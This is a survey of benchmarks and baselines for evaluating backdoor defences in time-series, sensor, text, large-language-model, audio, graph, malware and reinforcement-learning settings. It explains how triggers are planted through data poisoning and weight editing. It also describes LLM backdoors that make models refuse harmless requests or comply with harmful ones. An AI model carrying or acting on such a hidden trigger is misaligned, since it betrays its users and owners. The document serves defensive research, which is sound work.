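# Benchmarks and baselines for evaluating backdoor defences outside image classification

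## How backdoor defences work and how they are tested

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that a particular input pattern, the trigger, switches on. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when the trigger is present it gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, explains that attackers can plant a backdoor by altering some of the training data, tampering with the training code or changing the model's weights directly.

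Backdoors are a risk because few organisations collect all their own data and do all their own training. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) considered a customer who sends a dataset to an outside firm, receives a trained model and checks its accuracy on held-out examples. A backdoored model passes this check because none of those examples contains the trigger.

Research on backdoors began with images. BadNets (2017) was the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, according to *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022), and the first defences followed a year later. Work on sensor readings and other time series started after that and is still a small part of the field.

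### A backdoor in a sensor model

A phone or smartwatch contains an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, and usually a gyroscope, which measures rotation. A classifier can predict the wearer's activity from these signals. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which software cuts the signal into fixed-length segments and the classifier gives each segment one label. Two of the paper's datasets have six activity classes each, one with nine sensor features and the other with twelve.

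Suppose an attacker alters 500 of the 10,000 training segments for such a classifier, adding the same short wiggle to the accelerometer signal in each and changing the labels to "sitting". The poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data altered, is 5%. The model still learns to recognise walking and climbing stairs, but it also learns to label segments containing the wiggle as "sitting". Anyone who can add the wiggle to the live signal can then make a walking person register as seated.

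In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to segments that already show sitting. No label is wrong, so a defence that looks for mislabelled examples will miss the attack. Attackers can also vary the trigger from one input to the next, and a defence that looks for a single recurring pattern may miss this.

Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih (2026), in *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, report a successful backdoor in an activity recogniser at a poisoning rate of 10%. They call that rate very small, although Abad and colleagues found 1% and 5% to be the most common rates in the literature. The attacker in Chathoth and Lee's study learns by repeated queries which disturbances fool the classifier, without altering the classifier or its training data. This is not a backdoor in the sense used here, and a defence that removes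 implanted behaviour would have nothing to remove.

### Classification and forecasting

A time series is a set of measurements in time order. In time-series classification, the model gives one label to a whole series or segment, as the activity recogniser does. In forecasting, it predicts future values. Forecasting has no label for the attacker to change, so the attacker picks a target pattern, a sequence of values that the model should forecast whenever the trigger has just occurred. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of attack for series with several variables. The attacker writes the trigger into the training data with the target pattern directly after it, and the model learns that the pattern follows the trigger.

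In forecasting, a channel is one measured variable, such as one sensor on a road or one reading from a spacecraft. A window is the stretch of past and future values that makes up one training example. Lin and colleagues used windows of 12 past and 12 future steps, with a trigger of 4 steps and a target pattern of 7. A poisoning rate in forecasting has two parts, the share of time steps and the share of channels, and they poisoned 3% of the time steps and 30% of the channels.

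Forecasting models are often trained on overlapping windows of a time series. With 24 steps to a window and a new window starting at every step, a single altered reading appears in as many as 24 training examples. Some of these contain the whole trigger and others only part of it, and most channels may be clean in all of them. Many image defences start by sorting examples into clean and poisoned, but forecasting windows, unlike pictures, often don't fit entirely into either group.

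### Four points at which a defence can act

Researchers commonly sort defences by when in the model's life cycle they are applied. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) both use four stages.

Before training, the defender can filter the data, assuming that poisoned examples differ statistically from clean ones. Spectral Signatures (2018), for instance, looks for outliers in a model's internal representation of the training examples.

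During training, the defender can limit what the model learns from suspect data. The best-known method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL, 2021), relies on the observation that a model learns the link between trigger and label faster than it learns the real task. ABL trains for a few rounds, sets aside the few examples on which the model's error is lowest, and later trains the model to get those examples wrong (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*).

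After training, the defender can repair or inspect the model. Fine-Pruning (2018) removes the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the model briefly on clean data. For each possible label, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest change to the input that produces that label, and treats an unusually small change as a likely trigger.

Once a model is in use, the defender can leave it unchanged and flag triggered inputs as they arrive. STRIP (2019) alters each input in several ways and flags it if the model's output hardly changes, since a trigger tends to override everything else in the input.

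The boundaries between the stages are not always clear. Nguyen and colleagues place Spectral Signatures before training, Abad and colleagues place it during training, and Wu and colleagues place it after. Each choice is defensible, because the method uses a trained model to find the bad examples and the defender then retrains without them. Two papers may therefore mean different methods by "pre-training defences", so it helps to check which ones each paper counts. The stages have also received uneven attention. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed act after training, and about a third act during it.

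What a defender needs depends on the stage at which the defence acts. Filtering requires access to the training data, which the buyer of a finished model does not have. A defence that runs while the model is in use must keep pace with live data. Many defences, including Fine-Pruning and STRIP, also need a trusted clean subset, a small set of data known to be free of poison. A person can often assemble one for images by looking at them. Lin and colleagues point out that people cannot judge a plotted series in the same way without specialist knowledge, and Nguyen and colleagues therefore consider this requirement expensive for time series.

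Attackers can adapt to these defences. Liu and colleagues found that pruning alone worked against three existing attacks. They then designed an attack that put the clean and hidden behaviour in the same neurons, where pruning could not separate them, so they added the retraining step. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. About 58% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' survey were tested against one.

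### The basic scores

Tests of backdoor defences for classifiers mainly measure clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. ASR is the share of triggered inputs to which the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label. A good defence lowers ASR while keeping clean accuracy high.

The activity recogniser described earlier might be tested on 1,000 segments, of which 200 show sitting. The backdoored model labels 940 of the 1,000 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 800 segments that show other activities. The 200 sitting segments are left out because "sitting" is the correct label for them, so including them would inflate the ASR. The model labels 776 of the 800 triggered segments "sitting", an ASR of 97%. After a defence is applied, it labels 920 of the 1,000 original segments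 correctly and 40 of the 800 triggered ones "sitting". Clean accuracy has fallen by 2 percentage points to 92%, and ASR by 92 points to 5%.

A model with a low ASR can still misclassify triggered inputs. Of the 760 triggered segments no longer labelled "sitting", it might label 600 correctly and mistake the other 160 for some third activity. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label. In this example it would be 600 out of 800, or 75%.

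Defences that flag inputs give each one a suspicion score. The usual measure of how well these scores separate triggered inputs from clean ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly picked triggered input scores higher than a randomly picked clean one. If two triggered inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the triggered input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

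Forecasts are neither right nor wrong, so forecasting studies measure distance. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between forecast and reference, ignoring sign:

MAE = (1/n) · Σ |forecastᵢ − referenceᵢ|

Clean error (MAE_C) measures how far the forecast on inputs without a trigger is from the true future, so lower is better. Target error (MAE_P) measures how far the forecast on triggered inputs is from the attacker's target pattern. A low target error means the attack works, so a defender wants it high, but it also rises when a defence ruins the model.

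Lin and colleagues trained a forecasting model, FEDformer, on PEMS03, a road-traffic dataset. With clean training data, its clean error was 15.78 and its target error (MAE_A in their notation), the distance between its forecasts and the attacker's pattern, was 39.86. With poisoned training data, its clean error was 16.34 and its target error was 14.05. Poisoning cut the target error by almost two thirds, but the owner would hardly notice the rise in clean error.

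### What benchmarks and baselines are for

A score of 5% means little by itself because it depends on the attack, the poisoning rate, the model and the data, all of which a tester can choose. A benchmark removes that choice by fixing the data, models, attacks, rules and metrics, so that different defences can be compared.

Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench because researchers were comparing new methods with few earlier ones, on few datasets and under differing assumptions about the attacker. It includes code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, and its evaluations cover 11,492 pairings of attack and defence across four datasets, four model architectures and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Defences need to be compared under fixed rules because the results can depend on the poisoning rate. Against several defences that retrain the model on clean data, including Fine-Pruning and Neural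 Cleanse, attacks succeeded more often as the poisoning rate rose, but much less often at the highest rates. Such a defence could therefore look better if tested only at 10% than if tested at 5%. All four datasets consist of images, and shared benchmarks of this kind are scarce for other types of data.

A baseline is whatever a researcher compares a new defence with, whether or not a benchmark exists. Five kinds appear in this literature.

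The undefended model is the backdoored model with no defence applied. Testing it shows whether the attack works. If the attack already fails on this model, its failure on a defended model is not evidence that the defence works.

A trivial baseline is an answer that needs no method. A classifier that outputs "walking" for every input has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero against the "sitting" backdoor, but it is useless. In *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) scored an all-zero submission to a contest to reconstruct hidden triggers in spacecraft forecasting models, which gives a minimum score that any useful method must beat.

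An established defence is one that other researchers have already tested on the same kind of data and task. Image researchers have many to choose from and often rely on older ones. STRIP and Fine-Pruning are the second and third most popular comparison methods in Abad and colleagues' survey, and the newest of the most frequently used methods is ABL, from 2021. Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were no established defences for time series.

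Researchers who lack an established defence usually use an adapted baseline, a defence built for another kind of data or task and modified to run on the new one. The modification can be slight or substantial. Fine-Pruning stops removing neurons when accuracy drops too far, but accuracy doesn't apply to a forecaster, so Nguyen and colleagues replaced accuracy-based criteria with MAE. Kotowski and colleagues had to write a new objective for the trigger search from Neural Cleanse, because a forecaster has no labels to search through.

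The clean-trained reference is the same model trained on unpoisoned data. It shows what a perfect defence would achieve. In the traffic example, the figures of 15.78 and 39.86 serve as this reference, but only approximately, because Lin and colleagues computed the second on inputs without a trigger.

Most of these kinds appear together in an experiment by Jiang and colleagues on ECG5000, a set of heart recordings. They poisoned 10% of the training data with TimeTrojan-DE, an attack made for time-series classifiers, and compared their own defence, E2ABL, with methods from image research.

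| Model | Kind of comparison | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Undefended model | 98.2% | 86.4% |
| Fine-Pruning | Adapted baseline | 29.4% | 63.1% |
| ABL | Adapted baseline | 1.9% | 92.6% |
| E2ABL | New defence | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| Trained without poison | Clean-trained reference | not applicable | 99.6% |

Fine-Pruning cut ASR by more than two thirds, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 23 points relative to the undefended model. Even E2ABL, the best of the defences, left the model 3.6 points below the reference trained on poison-free data. Comparing the defences only with each other would miss this gap.

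Abad and colleagues recommend also testing a defence where there is no backdoor, a case they found most papers do not discuss. Jiang and colleagues tested this case on poison-free ECG5000 data, where Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 95.5% and E2ABL lowered it to 99.4%. An owner who applies a defence without knowing whether anyone has tampered with the data loses this accuracy even if the data is clean.

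## Which backdoor benchmarks exist outside images

### What BackdoorBench fixes

BackdoorBench, the image benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is a useful comparison for the others. A user picks a dataset, a model architecture, an attack and a poisoning rate. The software poisons the data and trains the backdoored model in a standard way, so every defence starts from the same model, and the same code computes all the scores. Wu and colleagues also publish a leaderboard, the poisoned data and the trained models, so a researcher can test a new defence on the same models as earlier defences without rebuilding them.

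The benchmark also fixes how to combine scores. One of its measures, the defence effectiveness rate (DER), sets the fall in ASR against the fall in clean accuracy:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

For the activity recogniser described earlier, ASR fell by 0.92 and clean accuracy by 0.02, which gives a DER of 0.95. Applying no defence scores 0.5. The formula weights a point of lost accuracy and a point of ASR removed equally, but the owner of a safety-critical model might well weigh them differently.

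BackdoorBench has code for more methods than Wu and colleagues tested. They ran 12 attacks against 16 defences, which would make 15,360 pairings across all their datasets, architectures and poisoning rates, but they report only 11,492. They also chose methods partly for ease of reproduction and left out those with too many settings or unstable results, so a defence's absence from the benchmark doesn't mean it works badly.

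Defence performance varies even between image datasets. Most defences had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet, the largest of the four datasets, than on the three smaller ones. Text and sensor data differ far more from these datasets than the datasets differ from one another, so a BackdoorBench ranking may not hold for them.

### How much of the research concerns images

The survey by Abad and colleagues gives the best available count. It covers 181 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus STRIP and Fine-Pruning, two popular comparison methods published elsewhere. It otherwise leaves out journals and other conferences, so it may undercount work on sensors and industrial systems that appeared in specialist outlets.

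Images are the most common kind of data in these papers. Text has received more attention since 2022, and other kinds remain rare, though less so than in the early years. Abad and colleagues classify 140 defences as working on a single kind of data and 20 as working on several, and do not account for the other 23 of their 183. Of the 20 that work on several kinds, 70% act on the model's parameters, compared with 44% of those that work on one. This makes sense, since every neural network has parameters, whatever kind of data it takes as input.

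The choice of images is narrow too. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. The paper's conclusion describes the 73% as tested *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but the weaker claim is safer because most of the papers use three datasets.

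A typical paper compares its defence with five or six others, but four papers compare with none. About 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences report the attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy, so readers often cannot tell how much a defence harmed the model. About 5% of papers report how long the defence takes to run.

Abad and colleagues experiment only on images because, they say, images dominate the literature. Their practical findings therefore rest on the same kind of data as most of the work they criticise.

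### Text and language models

Text has the most benchmark support after images. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six earlier benchmarks and marked three as supporting text: OpenBackdoor, Backdoor101 and BackdoorBench, which has separate code for text. It marked none as supporting audio.

Most early work on text dealt with classifiers, such as a model that labels a film review positive or negative. A large language model writes open-ended text, which gives the attacker many more possible goals, such as making the model refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones (jailbreaking) or speak badly of a particular company. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for these cases, with eight attacks, seven defences and six model architectures. Five of the attacks poison the training data, one edits the model's weights, one steers its internal activations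 and one plants a false reasoning step in the worked examples of a prompt. This last attack changes neither training nor weights, so it is not a backdoor in the sense used here.

BackdoorLLM reports ASR both with and without the trigger. This matters because a language model may do what the attacker wants without any backdoor. An unpoisoned Mistral-7B model complied with 83% of the harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the backdoored versions complied with 89% on average, so almost all of that ASR was present before the poisoning. For Llama-2-13B the same two figures are 16% and 90%, so the backdoor explains most of the score. A tester needs the unpoisoned model's results to tell these two cases apart.

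The benchmark covers defences in much less depth than attacks. Li and colleagues tested defences only against data poisoning, because they found no public code for defences against the other kinds of attack, and they used only one model (Llama-2-7B-Chat) and two tasks. On the refusal task, the average ASR was 84.1% without a defence. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 38.0%, pruning to 27.2%, CROW to 4.7% and CleanGen to 0.1%. Pruning also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.7 to 11.9, while the other methods left it almost unchanged.

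On the jailbreaking task, CleanGen reduced ASR to 42.2%, while the other five methods in the comparison left it between 83.0% and 85.7%. It is unclear how much those five helped, because the paper reports two different ASRs for the undefended model on this task. If the average of 96.1% in the table of defence results is correct, each of the five lowered ASR by at least ten points. If the 84.2% in the table of attack results is correct, they had almost no effect.

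The lower value is probably correct. The five undefended scores in the defence table are identical to those the attack table gives for a different task, sentiment misclassification, which suggests a copying error. Li and colleagues also write that CROW and fine-tuning sometimes raised ASR on jailbreaking, which is true only if the lower scores are correct. The mistake in this one row of baseline figures makes five failed defences look modestly successful.

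Results from one seven-billion-parameter model are also weak evidence about models of other sizes. The weight-editing attack, BadEdit, reached an ASR of 99.5% on GPT-2 in one sentiment test and 60.7% on the larger Llama-3-8B. The attack through worked examples tended to be stronger on larger models. *ELBA-Bench* (2025) is another benchmark of backdoor attacks on large language models.

### Audio

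BackdoorMBTI is the benchmark that covers audio, which is closer to sensor data than text or images are because a sound recording is a time series. It has 11 datasets (four image, four text and three audio) and 17 attacks (eight image, five text and four audio). Its seven defences, which include STRIP, Fine-Pruning, ABL and Neural Cleanse, all run on images too, so none is made specifically for sound.

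Earlier research used images much more than audio, judging by the works that Yu and colleagues list for each dataset. They list 32 that used CIFAR-10, an image dataset, and three that used SpeechCommands, a set of short spoken words. They list none for their other two audio datasets, one for recognising music genres and one for identifying speakers.

Their published experiments use one dataset and one model for each kind of data. The audio experiments use SpeechCommands and a small convolutional network, with a poisoning rate of 10%. The table gives attack success rate (ASR) followed by clean accuracy, both in per cent, for data without added noise. CLP prunes parts of the network that react strongly to small changes in the input.

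| Defence | Blend attack | DABA attack | GIS attack | UltraSonic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 / 89.6 | 91.9 / 88.6 | 93.6 / 89.7 | 92.0 / 87.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3 / 91.0 | 31.4 / 90.7 | 1.6 / 90.6 | 0.3 / 89.3 |
| Fine-Pruning | 1.3 / 71.9 | 0.7 / 50.6 | 5.2 / 66.2 | 58.4 / 39.4 |
| ABL | 93.5 / 81.1 | 25.8 / 4.4 | 99.2 / 27.0 | no result |
| CLP | 95.6 / 89.6 | 91.8 / 88.6 | 93.6 / 89.7 | 92.0 / 87.7 |

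Plain fine-tuning on clean data did best by a wide margin. ABL failed on audio, although it removed the backdoor almost completely in most of the image tests. CLP left every score almost unchanged, which suggests that it removed nothing. Neural Cleanse has no audio results because the audio data did not meet its limits on input size. Fine-Pruning reduced accuracy by between 18 and 48 points, which is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues counting it among the methods with promising results in every domain.

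Pruning did worse on text. After Fine-Pruning, the text classifier's accuracy on a two-class task was close to 50% in every run, and its ASR was 100% in most runs and 0% in a few. A model that gives every input the same label would produce this pattern, with an ASR of 100% if that label is the attacker's and 0% if it is not. Yu and colleagues trace the failure to their pruning code's reliance on batch normalisation layers, which the text model, BERT, does not have.

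BackdoorMBTI also adds noise and wrong labels to the data, which would be valuable for sensors, whose readings are rarely clean. Yu and colleagues report that average detection accuracy rose from 62.8% on normal data to 65.5% with noisy inputs and 68.2% with a quarter of the labels wrong, though only the gain with wrong labels was statistically significant.

But accuracy is a poor measure here. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a detector that never flags anything is right about 90% of the time, which is better than all three averages. A detector can also gain accuracy just by flagging less. On images with the BadNets attack, wrong labels raised the accuracy of a method called Activation Clustering from 54.0% to 63.6%, but lowered the share of poisoned examples it caught from 45.1% to 33.6%.

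A defence's result from either BackdoorMBTI or BackdoorBench cannot serve as a baseline in the other, even on the same images. Undefended models in BackdoorMBTI reach about 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a similar network in BackdoorBench, trained without poisoned data, reaches 93.65%. Poisoning alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two benchmarks probably train their models differently.

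### Graphs

A graph is a set of nodes and the links between them, such as the accounts in a social network. Graph researchers share standard datasets, but in recent papers they have chosen the rest of the benchmark, including the attacks and defences, by habit. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) tests a defence called SimGuard on six common datasets against four attacks: SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) compares a new attack with the same four. Both papers use the same three defences designed for graph backdoors: Prune, OD and RIGBD.

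This overlap makes the two papers easier to compare, but it is only a convention that other researchers depart from. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) tests a defence against three attacks, of which only GTA appears under the same name in the other two papers. It compares the defence with Prune, randomised smoothing and a version of ABL adapted from images.

The SimGuard comparison also reflects the shortage of established defences. It includes RobustGCN and GNNGuard, two models not designed to defend against backdoors, because earlier papers had used them. Beating these two is weaker evidence than beating RIGBD. A full graph benchmark would need at least two tracks, because existing attacks target either the labels of single nodes or the label of a whole graph.

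### TrojAI

TrojAI covers the widest range of domains. It is a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, which announced it in 2019 and started it in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists 27 datasets: six each for image classification, text tasks and cybersecurity, four for reinforcement learning, three for large language models and two for finding objects in images. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds, plus a preliminary one numbered zero. Neither list includes a time-series or audio task.

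Yu and colleagues list TrojAI as covering only images in their comparison of benchmarks. This was already out of date, since TrojAI's first text round dates from March 2021. In the final list, 19 of the 27 datasets do not involve images.

In TrojAI, unlike in BackdoorBench, a contestant's program examines one trained model at a time and gives the probability that it contains a backdoor. The datasets contain 19,264 models in all, and about half the models in each dataset have a backdoor. The contestant is in the position of someone who buys a finished model, so defences that filter the training data were mostly outside TrojAI's scope.

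The rules are stricter than in the other benchmarks. The organisers released some models for practice and kept the test models on NIST's own machines. Contestants submitted software, which ran there without internet access, so nobody could inspect the test models by hand. However, teams could submit about twice a day, which let them tune their programs to the test models by trial and error. The organisers held back another set of models to check for this.

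TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Many early detectors were usually right about which models had backdoors but gave badly calibrated probabilities. Teams spent a lot of effort on calibration and learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without helping them find more backdoors. The organisers later switched to AUROC, which does not depend on calibration.

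How the organisers made the models also affected which methods did well. Where possible, they trained each model from scratch so that the weights differed widely. For language models this cost too much, so they fine-tuned existing models instead. Reese and colleagues note that models fine-tuned from a common source are much easier to check by comparing weights, because any odd change from the source stands out. A detector's high score in a round with fine-tuned models may partly reflect this shortcut.

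Some backdoors were easy to detect for other reasons. In an early language-model round, one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrase appeared so often during poisoning that the model completed it whenever it was given "mercury", so a detector could find the trigger by looking for unusually predictable text. The organisers later changed how they made backdoors in language models.

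After four years of rounds, Reese and colleagues concluded that detection methods that work in one domain often fail in another. The general idea behind a method might still apply, but the teams had to do significant work to adapt it. Searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Analysing weights was faster and worked best on small models when clean examples were available for comparison.

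TrojAI covers many domains and tests strictly, but it has no common collection of defences that a newcomer could run on a new kind of data. Its leaderboard ranks teams, each with its own software. Rounds for repairing models came only in the last year and covered images and language models.

### Malware, network traffic and tabular data

When the data are not images, a benchmark has to restrict which triggers it allows. Any change to an image's pixels gives another image, but changing a computer file at random may break it. In the cybersecurity rounds, TrojAI's organisers therefore restricted triggers to changes that a real attacker could make.

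In the round on PDF files, the classifier receives 135 numbers for each document, such as the number of pages, and labels the document harmless or malicious. For the clean-label attack, the organisers identified the features that most influenced a clean model and used fixed values for three to 30 of them as the trigger. They kept a poisoned example only if a valid PDF could have those values.

The round on Android apps follows the same approach. Its data come from 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps. The features are true-or-false values, such as whether an app requests a given permission, and the trigger may alter only those for hardware components and permissions. Of the existing detection methods the organisers tried on these models, the best had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger, so a test with a single kind of trigger could have given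 a very different impression of how well it works.

Two rounds use network traffic, which arrives over time. The organisers arranged the first 784 bytes of each session as a 28-by-28 greyscale image, which let them use standard image models. This also makes image defences easy to apply, but success on these images would be weak evidence that a defence works on time series. The second of these rounds repeated the first with random network addresses, because models could otherwise learn to rely on the addresses.

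These rounds also come closest, among the benchmarks discussed here, to covering tabular data, meaning rows of separate features such as bank or patient records. The PDF and Android models take input in this form, but their rules about valid files don't apply to data such as loan applications. None of these benchmarks has a general track for tabular data.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent learns which actions to take by collecting rewards. A backdoor changes what the agent does over a series of steps, so there may be no single wrong label to count. TrojAI has four reinforcement learning rounds, with 1,912 models.

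Three of them take place in simple grid worlds. In LavaWorld, the agent must cross a grid to a goal square without stepping into lava. In poisoned training runs, the organisers used a rescaling of the numbers the agent observes as the trigger and rewarded the agent for entering the lava. An attacker could produce this trigger only by tampering with the signal between the sensor and the model. The trigger in the next version is a cross of five lava squares, which rarely occurs naturally in the grid. A third world requires the agent to remember what it saw earlier.

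The Safety Gymnasium round is the closest TrojAI comes to a test on sensor data. A simulated vehicle drives towards a target and avoids an obstacle, using lidar that measures the direction and distance of surrounding objects. Other objects normally wander at random. When they flank or follow the vehicle, the resulting pattern in the lidar readings triggers the backdoor, and the vehicle heads for the obstacle.

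The trigger in this round is a movement in the real scene, which an attacker might plausibly use to reach a physical sensor. But the models control a vehicle, whereas those in the time-series studies discussed earlier classify or forecast, and contestants had to judge whole models. The round gives no baseline for a defence that filters sensor recordings or repairs a forecaster. The closest existing test is the European Space Agency's spacecraft contest, mentioned earlier, which covers only trigger reconstruction.

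| Domain | Shared benchmark | Attacks | Defences | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | BackdoorBench | 20 | 32 | Main experiments cover 12 attacks and 16 defences |
| Text classification | BackdoorMBTI | 5 | 7 | Published results for one dataset and one model; two defences have no results |
| Large language models | BackdoorLLM | 8 | 7 | Defence results for one model and two tasks, against data poisoning only |
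| Audio | BackdoorMBTI | 4 | 7 | Published results for one dataset and one model; no audio-specific defence |
| Graphs | None in the papers discussed | 3 to 5 per paper | Each paper picks its own | No fixed rules; some baselines do not target backdoors |
| Malware and network traffic | TrojAI, six rounds | Set by the organisers, varying by round | Contestants' own detectors | No common set of defences; no repair task |
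| Tabular data | No general track; TrojAI's PDF and Android rounds come closest | As for malware | As for malware | Rules apply only to software files |
| Reinforcement learning | TrojAI, four rounds | Triggers combined with altered rewards | Contestants' own detectors | Simulated worlds only; no repair task |
| Time series | None of the above; one contest on spacecraft forecasting | Set by the contest | Contestants' own methods | No common test for filtering data or repairing models |

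## Why time-series and sensor studies are hard to compare

Many tests of defences on time series appear in papers that introduce a new attack. The researchers choose their own data, models and poisoning rate, then run a few defences to show that the attack still works against them. They have little reason to make those defences work as well as possible, and their results are seldom comparable with those of other studies.

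### What the attack papers tested

*Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced TimeTrojan, one of the first attacks made for time-series classifiers. In tests with six classifiers and six datasets, it reached an ASR of 100% in most cases without reducing clean accuracy. Others have since run it under different conditions. Jiang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data with it in the ECG5000 experiment described earlier, while Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 50% in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*. Huang and colleagues ran it on only three small datasets because it is slow. Making its triggers for 352 training series took about 34 hours, compared with 28 seconds for another attack, TSBA, and 19 seconds for their own, FreqBack.

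TSBA, from *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, trains a second network to produce a different trigger for each series. FreqBack concentrates the trigger in the frequencies the model is most sensitive to. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can change a finished model but has never seen its training data. This attacker continues training the model on an unrelated dataset, with and without the trigger.

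The table compares these three attacks with Lin and colleagues' forecasting attack, BackTime, and Chathoth and Lee's attack on activity and gait sensors. Names such as TCN and LSTM refer to neural network designs.

| Attack | Data | Models | Poisoning rate | Defences tried and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSBA | 13 classification datasets | TCN, ResNet, LSTM; FCN for the defence tests | 10% of series | Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning each cut ASR by less than 10 points |
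| FreqBack | 8 classification datasets | BiRNN, LSTM, CNN, TCN, DynamicConv | 50% of series | Neural Cleanse found the target label in 3 of 15 models; Fine-Pruning left average ASRs of 59% to 95%; after Feature Shift Tuning, ASR stayed high or accuracy fell |
| TrojanTime | 8 classification datasets | InceptionTime, LSTMFCN, MACNN, TCN | None; the attacker has no training data | Its own unlearning defence left average ASRs of 2.5% to 53.3% on four datasets |
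| BackTime | 5 forecasting datasets | 3 forecasting models | 3% of time steps, 30% of channels | Anomaly detectors only |
| Activity and gait attack | 3 sensor datasets | One network for gait, another for activity | None; the classifier is unaltered | Pruning left ASR at 98%; activation clustering did not separate triggered inputs; adversarial training cut ASR from 91% to 87% once the attacker had adapted |

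The anomaly detectors in the BackTime row check whether poisoned data look unusual. They do not repair a model or stop it learning the backdoor, so the original BackTime experiments provide no baseline for defences that do. *BadTime* (2025) describes a later forecasting attack that controls up to 720 future steps, compared with at most 12 for the leading earlier attack. It reduces error on the attacked variables by an average of 57% relative to that attack, and changes clean error by less than 1%. A defence that works on 12-step forecasts would need a new test on 720-step forecasts.

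The three classification attacks look easier to compare because they all use public datasets and report ASR and clean accuracy. They share the following choices.

| Pair | Datasets in common | Models in common | Defences in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSBA and FreqBack | ElectricDevices, UWave | LSTM, TCN | Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning |
| TSBA and TrojanTime | BirdChicken, ECG5000, Earthquakes, Haptics, Wine | TCN | None |
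| FreqBack and TrojanTime | None | TCN | None |

No two of the three papers test a defence on the same type of model. The defence tests for TSBA all use FCN, which the other two papers do not use. The TSBA paper also reports only the fall in ASR, which it calculates from a table of attack results that leaves out FCN, so readers cannot work out what ASR remained.

### The same defence with different results

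Two papers report nearly the same experiment. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* and Huang and colleagues both tested Fine-Pruning, with a 30% pruning rate, against TSBA on UWave, a set of hand gestures recorded by an accelerometer. ASR fell by 3.7 points in the first paper and from 99.0% to 55.4% in the second, where clean accuracy also fell from 73.6% to 55.5%.

Several differences could explain the gap. The poisoning rate was 10% of the training data in the first paper and 50% in the second. The first paper reports results for one model, while the second averages results over five others. Huang and colleagues pruned single weights instead of whole neurons in their recurrent and self-attention models, so their Fine-Pruning average combines two procedures. The versions of UWave also differ in size, with 4,478 series in the first paper and 440 in the second, though both have eight classes,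 three channels and 315 time steps. With these differences, we can't tell from these papers whether TSBA resists Fine-Pruning.

The choice of target labels also affects ASR. Researchers usually pick one target label for all triggered inputs, but Huang and colleagues also tested a harder version that gives each input a random wrong label as its target. TSBA's average ASR on UWave was 99.0% with a single target and 11.8% with random ones, roughly chance level for eight classes.

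Chathoth and Lee define ASR as the share of triggered inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which could include mistakes the attacker did not choose. Adding random noise gave an ASR of 67% on UCI HAR, one of their activity datasets, while the same kind of noise gave 7% on their gait data. An ASR of 67% would therefore be strong evidence of a working trigger on the gait data but almost no evidence of one on UCI HAR.

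### What the shared datasets fix

Time-series researchers have standard datasets in the UCR archive (University of California, Riverside), which covers data with one variable, and the UEA archive (University of East Anglia), which covers data with several. Each dataset has a training part and a test part, so researchers can compare a new classifier's test accuracy with published results. But neither archive fixes an attack, a trigger size, a target label, a poisoning rate or the clean data that a defender may use.

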